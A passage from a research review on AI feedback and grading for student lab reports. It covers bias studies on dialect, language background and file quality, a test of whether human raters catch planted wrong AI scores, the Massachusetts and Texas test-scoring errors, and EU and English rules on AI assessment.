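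The extra step took more time, so some of the benefit may come from working longer on each text, an effect that the study can't separate out. The experiment also had no group without feedback, and Ates did not count how many of GPT-5's comments were wrong, so the results do not show how much harm errors do. An exploratory analysis suggested that going straight to the AI comments was a bigger disadvantage for students who started out less skilled at using feedback. These students may also be the least able to spot a wrong comment.

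For large courses, Ates recommends that students evaluate their own work and then read AI comments, because a version that adds classmates and a memo takes more organisation and did not differ reliably from the simpler one. In a lab course, before opening the comments, students could list the two weakest points of their draft and say how sure they are of their uncertainty calculation.

### Motivation and teachers who use AI

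Feedback can also affect how much students care about a subject. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Turkey that raises this concern, although the trial did not involve lab reports, and teachers mainly used the AI tool to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams rather than feedback. Some middle and high school teachers received the tool, while others taught as usual. The trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students over ten weeks, according to Barshay's Hechinger Report article *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026).

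Students whose teachers had the tool found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, which puts the average student at about the 46th percentile of the other group if motivation follows a bell curve. Average achievement did not change, but both achievement and confidence fell among students of teachers whose classes had done worse before the trial.

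The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they can't say why this happened. The results are also harder to interpret because teachers in the comparison group were free to use other AI tools. Sungu told Barshay that weaker teachers may use AI material as it is, while stronger teachers revise it. If assistants treat AI comments the same way, students of the least experienced assistants would get the most unedited feedback, but this is speculation.

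AI feedback has also increased motivation when students would otherwise have received no feedback. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) cites a randomised trial in which high school students learning English revised their essays better and were more motivated when they received AI feedback than when they received none.

### When students would otherwise get no feedback

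The case for imperfect AI feedback is strongest in courses where staff have no time to comment on drafts. Many of the reports that Kim and Riley collected had no comments from anyone. At ten minutes per draft, the estimate for Cincinnati's assistants, a person would need 62 hours for the 374 drafts in Bristol, while the computer took about six. At Durham, markers write comments, but students wait two weeks for them, and one student in the trial said they stopped thinking about the report while they waited.

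Mistakes in AI feedback also do the least harm on a draft, because a student who doubts a comment can ask a teacher or classmate before the report is graded. After grading, the same comment may already have lowered the mark.

Some errors in AI feedback may be worth accepting. Suppose a draft contains five mistakes and a tool performs as well as the GPT-5 checker did on research papers, finding 60% of mistakes with 83% of its criticisms correct. The student would learn of three of the mistakes and get a false flag in a little more than half of such drafts. Without the tool, the student might hand in all five. This only works if the student can recognise the false flag and does not assume that everything the tool left unflagged is correct.

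Some evidence for AI feedback comes from other kinds of student work. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), students in an online experiment improved from pretest to posttest whether they got feedback from AI or from educators. The two groups' gains did not differ significantly, but this does not establish that the gains were equal, so the word "equivalent" in the title overstates the result.

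AI can also help teaching assistants give more feedback. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), assistants who had finished grading written assignments could choose whether to add feedback. For a random half of the students on each assignment, they received an AI draft that they could use, edit or ignore, and they gave more feedback as a result. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a trial in which 11 assistants and their sections were randomly assigned to work with or without AI suggestions. Students revised their writing better when their assistants had the suggestions. In both trials, the assistants decided what feedback students would read.

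The case for AI feedback is weaker when students can get feedback from one another. In the experiment by Ates, GPT-5 comments improved drafts more than classmates' comments did, but results on the later test were similar. The Bristol respondents also said they learned more from peer review than from AI feedback. A course with time for peer review may gain little by replacing it with AI comments, and more by combining the two.

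Nobody seems to have run the trial that would settle the matter for lab reports. It would give some students AI comments on a draft and others none, then have both groups write their next report without AI. A course set up like Bristol's could do this with little extra effort by giving the comments to a random half of the volunteers on the first report and to everyone on a later one.

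## Whether students from different groups get the same marks and comments

A tool that is right nine times in ten may be wrong more often for some students than others, and its average accuracy will not show this. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI marks or comments on lab reports differ between groups of students. In Cincinnati, the human teaching assistants' marks favoured engineering majors. Tests for group differences in AI marking have used short science explanations, mathematics answers and, most often, school essays. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies, only seven of which used writing for a subject course such as physics.

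*NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations* (Kim, Passonneau and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to a study of lab reports. It analysed essays in which 307 eighth-graders explained their roller coaster designs in terms of potential and kinetic energy. Compared with manual assessment, an automated tool called PyrEval did not penalise essays with non-standard writing. PyrEval is a specialised program rather than a chatbot, so this result may not hold for ChatGPT.

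### Label tests and group comparisons

In a label test, researchers submit the same text several times and change only what the prompt says about the student, for example that the student is Black or White. Since the text is identical, a consistent difference in the results must come from the label. Marks also vary from run to run, so researchers need many texts or repeated runs to tell whether a difference is consistent. A label test cannot show which mark is right. It also misses any bias triggered by the writing, because the writing never changes. To look for that bias, some researchers reword the text and try to keep its content the same.

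A label describing a student's background can do harm only if it reaches the model. Education Week (2026) notes that AI tools may work inside learning-management systems (the websites that hold a school's courses and records), which may include students' background details. A model may treat everything in its prompt as relevant to the task, including a Spanish-sounding name that a teacher could ignore.

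In a group comparison, researchers compare the tool's marks with human marks on the same work by real students, group by group. This captures the effect of real differences in writing, but it cannot show what causes a difference, because the groups may also differ in schooling, topic and vocabulary. If the human markers are biased, a tool that copies them will look fair.

A gap in average marks between groups does not by itself show that a grading tool is biased. Suppose teachers give first-language writers an average of 8.0 on a lab report and second-language writers 7.0. A tool that gives them 7.5 and 6.5 is equally harsh to both groups. A tool that gives them 7.5 and 6.0 takes an extra half point from the second-language writers, and someone should find out why. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* reports that ChatGPT gave essays by Black students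 moderately lower scores than those by Asian and Pacific Islander students, but that demographic bias was minimal.

A smaller gap between a stronger and a weaker group does not prove that a tool is fair either. A model that pulls marks towards the middle, as all three models did in the UK study of psychology assignments, will narrow that gap. It will seem to favour the weaker group, but the best students in both groups will lose marks.

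Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing students who got the same human mark, but then luck in the human marks can look like bias. Suppose one group averages 6 and the other 8, and the reliability of the marks within each group is 0.7. A student from each group gets a 7. The student from the lower-scoring group was probably a little lucky and the other a little unlucky, so the best estimates of their reports' quality are 6 + 0.7 × (7 − 6) = 6.7 and 8 + 0.7 × (7 − 8) = 7.3. Even a perfect grader would mark them 0.6 points apart on average.

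### Marks for science explanations in weaker language

The most relevant evidence on marks comes from Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*. They used 116 answers, averaging 35 words, in which ninth-graders in Hamburg explained why an astronaut in space cannot hear a colleague shouting but can hear him faintly once their helmets touch.

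An expert scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for understanding, and separately from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling. Suppose one student writes that sound needs a medium and the touching helmets provide one, and another writes that the noise has nothing to go in out there, but the helmets touch so it goes through. The physics is the same, but the second student would score lower for language.

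Feser and Tschisgale then tested 11 automated scorers. Nine were programs trained on marked explanations, and the other two were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which received the scoring scheme in a prompt. All 11 were more likely to score an explanation too low when its language was weaker, even after the researchers accounted for the expert's score for understanding. One step down the language scale multiplied the odds of too low a score, rather than the right one, by 1.3 to 3.9. Leaving aside scores that are too high, if a student had a 10% chance of too low a score, one step down would raise that chance to between 13% and 30%.

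The association was statistically significant for only five of the 11 scorers, but with 116 explanations, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. The consistent direction across scorers is weaker evidence than 11 separate studies would be, because all the scorers marked the same explanations. Nine of the scorers did not inflate scores for well-written explanations, so the main problem was that students who wrote less well lost credit. GPT-4.1 already scored 23% of explanations too low and only 4.5% too high.

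Random error in the expert's scores could explain a little of this. Students with better language also tended to understand more, so language carries some information about understanding that a slightly wrong expert score misses. But a second expert scored about a third of the explanations and agreed closely with the first (alpha of 0.92), so this effect is probably small. Earlier research found the same tendency in physics teachers, so a teacher who checks an AI mark may overlook the same correct but clumsy explanation.

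Results for English learners on science tests in California were more reassuring. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained versions of BERT, an older language model, on answers to 21 questions and checked whether AI scoring changed the gap between English learners and other students found under human scoring. They found no bias when about 30,000 or 1,000 answers by English learners were available for a question, but saw possible problems with about 200. A lab course that trained its own scorer would probably have even fewer. The result doesn't directly apply to chatbots, which teachers usually don't train on their students' answers.

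### Marks for the same answer in different words

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They reworded each answer in three ways and had two open models grade every version from 1 to 10. In the prompt, they told the models not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the reworded essays lost on average.

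| Change to the essay | LLaMA 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Phrasing typical of non-native speakers | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Spelling and grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The mathematics and programming answers lost almost no marks. Only one of their 12 comparisons was significant, a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen marked mathematics answers written in non-native phrasing. This suggests that in a lab report, wording would matter less for an uncertainty calculation than for the discussion, though nobody has tested that.

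Both models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, so the null result there doesn't rule out that a half-right calculation in clumsy English might lose partial credit. Interpreting the essay penalties also requires assuming that an argument rewritten in slang is as clear as before, although a loss of nearly two points is hard to explain by clarity alone.

A study of students' own writing also gave a null result. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025) studied 394 answers submitted on a learning platform by students at 75 schools, mostly in the southern United States. Each answer contained a grammatical feature of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent rules. The researchers replaced that feature with the standard form, changing "He done more than Andre" to "He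 did more than Andre", and had GPT-4o score both versions from 0 to 4.

The original answers scored 0.02 points lower on average than the reworded ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher. A large penalty for a single dialect feature is therefore unlikely. But many of the reworded answers still contained other non-standard features or typing errors, so the test could not measure the combined penalty for all of them. The test also had no human marks to check the scores against.

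When a second prompt told GPT-4o to treat dialect and standard English alike, scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the reworded ones. Siedahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that prompts can reduce bias. However, the second prompt also stopped requiring a complete explanation for a top answer, which may account for some or all of the rise.

Results on dialect in essay grading are less reassuring. *Language Models and Dialect Differences* (Ocumpaugh, Liu and Zambrano, 2025) varied the dialect features in an essay and had GPT-4 assess it. According to Siedahmed and colleagues, GPT-4's scores were biased, though slightly less so than those of human markers. Describing the dialect in the instructions reduced the bias but did not remove it.

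### Marks for real groups of essay writers

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues had GPT-4o score 5,592 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. About 10% of the writers were not native English speakers. In separate sessions, they had GPT-4o guess each writer's gender and whether English was their first language.

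GPT-4o guessed the writer's language background correctly for 82% of the essays on average, but always guessing "native" would have been right 90% of the time. It did better than that rule only on essays about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. For gender, it answered "uncertain" for 92% of the essays.

Among essays whose language background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native writers, on a scale from 1 to 6. Among the other essays, its average error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the non-native writers' marks were too high or too low.

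The guess could not have affected the score, because GPT-4o made it in a different session. A more likely explanation is that the essays it recognised had more visible signs of second-language writing, and that these signs, or something that goes with them, made the essays harder to score. Gender explained almost none of the variation in errors, and the average error was only about 0.06 points larger for girls.

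Other comparisons with human marks give mixed results. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) found that language models and an older scoring program both differed from human markers on English learners' essays, and that the older program's gaps were larger overall. In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS compared GPT-4o with human markers on 13,121 essays. GPT-4o gave lower scores overall and, according to FutureEd, marked Asian American students down slightly further. The researchers could not explain the extra penalty but thought it too large to ignore.

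One possible cause is AI's tendency to give marks near the middle of the scale. The Hechinger Report published a table from the ETS study showing that GPT-4o gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that human markers gave a 5. A model that marks down the best essays will lower a group's marks more if that group writes more of them, even if it treats equally good essays alike. That would still be unfair to strong writers, but the remedy would differ from that for a model that reacts to ethnicity.

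Demographic labels can also raise marks. *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, had ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 score writing by 652 adolescents with and without demographic details. Adding the details led to higher scores for several groups. A higher mark for the same text is still a bias, and it may keep a student from seeing that the work needs improving.

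### Comments that change with the label

Two students can get the same mark but comments that are not equally helpful. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested this in *Marked Pedagogies* with 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) commented on each essay several times. The prompt either left out the student's background or described it in one sentence, for example by saying that the student had a learning disability.

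For each label, the researchers identified the 20 words that most clearly set its comments apart. Comments for English learners used words such as "spelling", "tense" and "vocabulary" more often and "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. Comments for Black students contained more praise, including "powerful" and "excellent", and fewer words such as "unclear" and "evidence". "Love" was more common in comments for girls. The next table shows what share of the words in the comments came from each list, not counting common words and words about the topic.

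| Label added to the prompt | Without a label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |

The increases were almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose words that were common in the comments under each label and then counted them in those same comments. The table is more useful for comparing the labels. Describing a student as an English learner changed the comments far more than describing a student as female.

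One pupil's letter about whether a school should require community service gives an example of such a change. The pupil had apparently written that "we might have other important things to do". When the prompt described the pupil as Hispanic, GPT-4o suggested adding "like family responsibilities", although the sentence did not mention family. Every essay in the experiment received comments under each label, but Tan and colleagues print each example under only one. The table below therefore compares that comment with GPT-4o's comments on other passages, to show what the same sentence might have received under other labels.

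| Label | GPT-4o's comment | What the student would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | Add "like family responsibilities" | Insert a detail the model supplied |
| None | "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." | Look for evidence |
| English learner | "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." | Correct one letter |
| Learning disability | "try splitting this sentence into shorter ones" | Shorten the sentence |

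Feedback that corrects a student's English but not the physics could affect what the student learns. Suppose a student's timings show that a pendulum's period grows with the release angle, but the student writes, "The period don't depend of the angle because the numbers is almost same." A useful comment would ask the student to compare the difference between the periods with its uncertainty. A comment that corrected only the grammar would leave the wrong conclusion in place. If both comments came with the same mark, an audit that looked only at marks would miss the difference between them.

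Dialect may cause a similar problem even without a label. Siedahmed and colleagues report that GPT-4 struggled to give targeted feedback in a study by Ocumpaugh, Liu and Zambrano, partly because it misidentified parts of speech. Related work found that its feedback focused too much on sentences with dialect features.

The experiment by Tan and colleagues has limits. The prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which invites a model to use whatever the prompt says about the student. Simpler wording might also suit some students with learning disabilities. The researchers judged the patterns harmful, but no student received the comments, so nobody measured whether students' writing improved more under one label than another.

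Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels. The students' actual characteristics, which the model could infer only from the writing, often had about a tenth of the effect of a stated label. Keeping background details out of the prompt should therefore prevent much of the problem, though not the part that comes from the writing.

The results also depended on the topic. The lists of typical words for race and gender overlapped by only 24% to 38% between the letter on community service and an essay about a landform on Mars, while the lists for learning needs and motivation overlapped by 63% to 72%. Remarks about family and culture may therefore be rarer in comments on a pendulum report, but the shift from reasoning to grammar could well remain.

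A teacher reading comments one at a time is unlikely to notice these differences, which FutureEd says become clear only across hundreds of essays. A lab course could run its own label test by submitting a batch of old reports with and without a label, then counting how many comments in each set concern the data, the uncertainty and the conclusion.

### Photographed equations and low-resolution graphs

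Students whose lab reports include scans, photographed equations or low-resolution graphs may also receive more false flags, a risk the essay studies could not detect. No study seems to have measured this. It is an inference from the reading errors in Montevideo, such as the lost root sign, and it assumes that some groups of students submit harder-to-read files than others.

The format of a lab report plausibly depends on a student's resources and experience. A student with a laptop, an equation editor and plotting software can hand in a clean PDF. A student who shares a computer or writes reports on a phone may have to photograph handwritten equations and paste in a screenshot of a graph. Students who learned the software at school also have an advantage over those who first use it at university.

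Suppose each report contains ten correct formulas, and a tool wrongly criticises 2% of typed formulas and 15% of photographed ones. A report with typed formulas gets 0.2 false criticisms on average, and one with photographed formulas gets 1.5. If 10% of students in one group and 50% in another photograph their formulas, the first group averages 0.33 false criticisms per report and the second 0.85. The second group would get more than twice as many false criticisms for equally good physics, even though the tool follows the same procedure for everyone.

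Reading errors can also help a student, as the invented answer on the rotated exam page did. Poor files may therefore cause the AI to miss real mistakes as well as flag false ones, so their net effect on marks is uncertain. Both kinds of error are harmful in comments.

Most existing studies are designed in ways that exclude this problem. Siedahmed and colleagues removed answers that involved images. Label tests change the description of the student but not the file. Kafle, Vykopal and Švábenský (2027), in *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models*, did include images, in security reports by 105 cybersecurity students. Their best accuracy was 97% for text-only reports and 94% for reports with text and screenshots. But the two kinds of report had different rubrics, and all the teams worked on the same exercise platform, so the study does not compare students with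 better and worse equipment.

A course could test the risk by printing 20 typed reports, photographing the pages with a phone and grading both versions. Any consistent difference would come from the file, because the physics and the wording are identical. The course would then need to know who submits each kind of file, which it could learn from past submissions and by asking students what equipment they use.

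## Human checking of AI grades: a planted-error test, the Massachusetts essay scores and the rules

Most researchers who have tested AI on student work recommend that a teacher check its output before a grade counts. This works only if the teacher notices the wrong grades. Nobody seems to have measured how often teachers catch wrong AI grades on lab reports, so the evidence comes from ratings of teaching videos and from essays in state exams.

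### Twelve experts and 26 wrong scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that rates teaching videos and tested whether people notice when its scores are wrong. They recruited 12 raters from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and teaching experience. The raters watched 12 videos on topics such as Kepler's third law and meiosis, and gave each one ten scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing.

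In the first round, the raters worked alone. In the second, they saw the AI's score and explanation for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The researchers warned them that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores and not copy them, but did not mention having replaced some of the scores with wrong ones, each at least two points away from the original. After discarding eight doubtful cases, the researchers had 26 planted errors to analyse.

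The table counts a score as rejected if a rater put their agreement with it at 1 or 2.

| What the raters saw | Number of scores | Share of ratings that rejected the score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted score, too high | 9 | 51% |
| Planted score, too low | 17 | 40% |
| All planted scores | 26 | 44% |
| Correct AI score | 80 | 10% |

The raters let more than half of the errors pass, though sometimes with a neutral rating of 3 rather than an endorsement. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, which turn a 1 into a 5 or a 5 into a 1.

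Dong and colleagues call a score that is too high a false positive, which is like a missed error in a lab report, and a score that is too low a false negative, which is like a false flag. The raters were somewhat better at catching scores that were too high, but the comparison covers only 9 scores of one kind and 17 of the other, so a few hard cases could account for the gap. Earlier research found the opposite pattern in students, who had more trouble detecting feedback that wrongly called their answer correct.

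Raters rarely moved their own scores towards the wrong ones. The 12 raters gave 312 ratings across the 26 errors and changed about 66 of them (21%). About 11 of those changes (17%) went towards the wrong score.

That is less reassuring for grading than it sounds, because the raters had already given their own scores, which stood if they did nothing in the second round. When a teacher reviews a grade proposed by an AI, doing nothing leaves the AI's grade in place. A teacher who rejected wrong grades at the same rate as these raters would approve 56% of them.

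Such a teacher would also reject many correct grades. If an AI graded 100 reports and got 10 wrong, the teacher would reject an average of 4.4 of the wrong grades and 9 of the 90 correct ones, so only about a third of the rejections would be justified.

The test may have been easier than real grading. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a rater could confirm from the video itself, whereas in Montevideo, GPT-5.4's wrong comment on the misread s/√N looked sound until somebody opened the PDF. Their paper also describes changing the AI's scores but does not mention rewriting the explanations beside them, and an explanation that supported a different score would have revealed the error.

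The test may have been harder in another respect. The raters' own first scores agreed only moderately (alpha of 0.38), so a score two points off may have seemed defensible to some of them. A lab rubric with checkable requirements, such as a stated uncertainty, should give a teacher firmer grounds for rejecting a grade.

The AI also caught a mistake that all 12 raters had missed. The narration of one meiosis video placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, although cells copy their DNA earlier, in the S phase, and the raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. On the 86 scores that the researchers had not altered, the raters' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment.

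No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of that gain may come from taking a second look. One researcher also set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. Against references based only on the raters' first scores, the gain falls from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10. Still, a teacher who overrules the AI whenever the two disagree will sometimes delete a correct criticism.

### An essay that went from zero to six

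In 2025, scoring software gave wrong marks to real students on the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's school tests. Human scorers first mark thousands of essays, and the software, which is not a chatbot, learns from these examples to score new ones.

Massachusetts had tested automated essay scoring for years. *Analyzing the Use of Automated Scoring on Next-Generation MCAS Essays* (2019), a memo from the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE), describes very high agreement between the software and expert scorers in a first pilot. In a larger follow-up, the software rescored nearly 400,000 student responses.

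According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the software now gives the first score to every essay in grades 3 to 8, and a trained person also scores 10% of them. In grade 10, the software and a person each score every essay once.

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that in mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores did not fit the students' essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three essays. She found one score off by one point and another off by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

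After the department heard of the problem, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department says that the scores of randomly chosen batches of essays were also reviewed and that the problem was resolved by early August. Full score reports usually reach families in the fall. The public learned of the errors in September, when the television station NBC10 reported them and the department confirmed the report.

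The department stated that the errors affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or about one in 540, and an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. These figures are inconsistent, because 1,400 essays spread over 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

The statement gives the cause as a "temporary technical issue" but does not describe it. ClassCloud, an education newsletter and a weaker source, reports that students lost points for quoting a text without quotation marks. That alone should not produce a zero, because essays in grades 3 to 5 earn up to 4 points for developing ideas and up to 3 for the conventions of English, so a punctuation mistake should lower the score by 3 points at most. The software may have treated the unmarked quotations as copied text, but nobody has confirmed this.

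The 10% check did not keep the errors from reaching the districts. If all the affected essays were in grades 3 to 8, people would have reread about 140 of them, among roughly 75,000 reread in total. Two scorers often differ by a point or two, so 140 faulty scores could easily go unnoticed among ordinary disagreements. Someone who corrected one of those scores would have fixed that essay without learning that 1,400 shared the same fault. The state has not said whether the rereading found any of them. Crocker-Roberge told Boston.com that checking one essay in ten may not be enough for high-stakes results.

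In Massachusetts, people rather than the software score all the written answers in science, which are the answers closest to a lab report. In high school, two people score each answer.

The correction depended on arrangements that few lab courses have.

| What helped in Massachusetts | The same step in an ordinary lab course |
|---|---|
| The state released preliminary scores and gave districts time to report problems | Grades usually go straight to students, though a course could announce them as provisional |
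| A teacher saw both the essays and the scores | If an AI does the grading, perhaps nobody on the staff has read the report |
| The teacher could take the problem to district leaders and the state | The student often has to complain to the person who chose the tool |
| The contractor could score all the affected essays again | The course can regrade every report if it has kept the files, the prompt and the name of the model |

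In a lab course, a teacher can at least settle a single dispute in a few minutes by opening the student's PDF.

The discovery also depended on the error being surprising. A teacher who sees a zero on a competent essay will question it, but is unlikely to question a score that is two points too high on a weak essay.

### Appeals in Texas

Many schools in Texas have disputed scores on the state's STAAR tests. Since December 2023, the state has used an automated engine to score written answers, and people review a quarter of the scores. State officials stress that the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT.

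Texas schools made 2,758 requests to rescore answers on the STAAR reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). People did all the 2026 reviews and raised more than 13,300 scores, about one in five of those questioned. That share fell from about three in ten in 2025 because requests tripled while corrections doubled.

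People had given 42% of the scores that were raised on review, and the engine 58%, so human grades are worth appealing too. The engine alone grades most answers, so its share of the corrections is smaller than its share of the work. But people probably see more of the difficult answers, and schools presumably ask for reviews where they expect to gain, so these figures don't show whether the engine or people grade better.

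One school-accountability expert told Menchaca that requests rose because superintendents talked to one another and the press kept covering the subject. An error in a district that had not heard of the process would have gone uncorrected.

Small scoring errors can also add up to a change in a school's rating. According to the Austin Chronicle, humans raised the scores on about a third of the more than 5,000 tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring. After the Arlington district sent its tests back, 38 of its schools received higher ratings, in some cases by a whole letter grade.

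An appeal process for lab reports would have the same weakness, because confident students would use it more than others. A course can help by showing students the comment, criterion and passage behind each lost mark, so that they can decide whether to appeal without knowing how the tool works.

### European rules for AI that evaluates learning

The European Union's AI Act places the heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" in that class, at every level of education.

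Whether AI that evaluates lab reports is high-risk depends on how the school uses its output. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation. Under the draft, only AI that contributes to summative evaluation is high-risk. The draft gives examples from tests, quizzes and exams and doesn't mention lab reports, but it counts intermediate grades as summative if they contribute to a final grade.

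| Use of AI in a lab course | Classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| It proposes a mark that counts towards the course grade | High-risk |
| It comments on a draft, and the comments play no part in grading | Not high-risk |
| It writes progress reports that the teacher consults when setting grades | High-risk |
| A student chooses to run a draft through a chatbot | Not high-risk |
| It averages marks that teachers have already given | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
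| It looks for unusual patterns in a teacher's finished marks, and a person investigates them | Exempt, as a check on earlier decisions |

As the first row shows, a grading tool stays in the high-risk class even if a teacher approves its grades, because the European Commission includes systems that only propose grades. Montevideo's use of GPT-5.4 would therefore fall under the rules if its marks fed into real grades. Bristol's comments on drafts would not, unless staff also used them to set marks. The exemptions do not apply if the system profiles the student, for example by predicting how their studies will go.

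A general chatbot is harder to classify than a product sold for grading, because the classification depends on what a system is intended for, and ChatGPT was not designed specifically to grade lab reports. But a teacher who pastes 40 reports into it is still using it to evaluate learning outcomes, so a university would be wise to assume that the duties apply.

One of those duties, in Article 14 of the Act, concerns the problem in the video experiment. The article requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, and it names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. To comply in substance, a course would have to find out whether its assistants catch wrong grades, not just list a teacher as the reviewer.

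The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for education do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. The Commission's guidelines are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them, but notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

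### Exam rules in England and the United States

In its April 2024 policy on AI, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, said that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work did not comply with its rules for exam boards, which require human judgement. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), published on 18 November, concerns AI in coursework.

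Ofqual regulates the organisations that award qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels. Its rules can apply to practical work that counts towards one of these qualifications, but not to university lab reports or those a teacher marks for a school's own records. A British university that wanted AI to mark first-year physics reports would have to consult its own assessment regulations.

In the United States, rules for scoring state tests differ widely. Massachusetts and Texas have people check some of the machine's scores. In New Jersey, machines alone scored about 90% of the essays in one recent year, according to a state spokesman cited by ClassCloud. When New Hampshire paused its AI scoring, Gibson (2024) reported in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* that people would score the state's elementary and middle school essays for the first time in at least five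 years.

These rules all cover state tests, so none of them protects a student whose lab report gets a wrong grade from a chatbot. A state, school district or university may have its own policy on AI grading in courses, and a lab instructor would need to check that policy before using an AI grade without reviewing it.

### The time that checking takes

The main objection to human checking is that it uses up the time the AI saves. A spokesman for Texas's education agency told Menchaca that scoring all essays by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost $15 million to $20 million more a year and delay the results.

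In a lab course, checking everything could take longer than grading without AI. If a teacher spent 15 seconds comparing each of Montevideo's 48 comments per report with the PDF, a report would take 12 minutes. Cincinnati's assistants needed about 10 minutes to grade one themselves.

The usual reply is that the teacher only needs to check doubtful cases. Grading each report several times can help find these, but not when the model makes the same mistake every time. The reply also leaves out how the teacher should check, which affects the result as much as the number of reports does.

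The table again uses the class of 100 reports with 10 wrong grades, and assumes that marking a report from scratch takes ten minutes and gives the right grade. The last column assumes that the teacher instead looks at the AI's grade and rejects wrong ones as often as the video raters did.

| Reports the teacher checks | Time to mark them from scratch | Wrong grades corrected by marking from scratch | Wrong grades caught by looking at the AI's grade |
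|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 16.7 hours | 10 | 4.4 |
| 25 at random | 4.2 hours | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 25 doubtful ones that include 6 of the wrong grades | 4.2 hours | 6 | 2.6 |

Marking 25 well-chosen reports from scratch would correct more errors than glancing over all 100 AI grades. This result depends on the invented figure of 6 out of 10, which a course would have to measure for its own tool. If the reports are chosen no better than by chance, the teacher would correct only 2.5 wrong grades on average and may wrongly believe that the other reports were graded correctly.

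A random sample instead shows whether the tool fails often, and it has to be reasonably large. If a teacher checks 10 of the 100 reports at random, there is a 67% chance that the sample contains at least one of the 10 wrong grades. If the teacher notices errors at the raters' rate, the chance of finding any falls to 37%. Massachusetts could in principle detect a rare fault because it reread tens of thousands of essays, but a single lab course can detect only common ones.

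Teachers should therefore mark the sampled reports before they see the AI's grades, and let a spreadsheet compare the two. The video raters had also scored everything first, yet they rejected fewer than half of the wrong scores when asked how far they agreed with them. A spreadsheet can flag a three-point gap without relying on the teacher to judge whether it is large. The teacher would still have to decide which score was right, and as the Cincinnati marks showed, it will not always be the human's.

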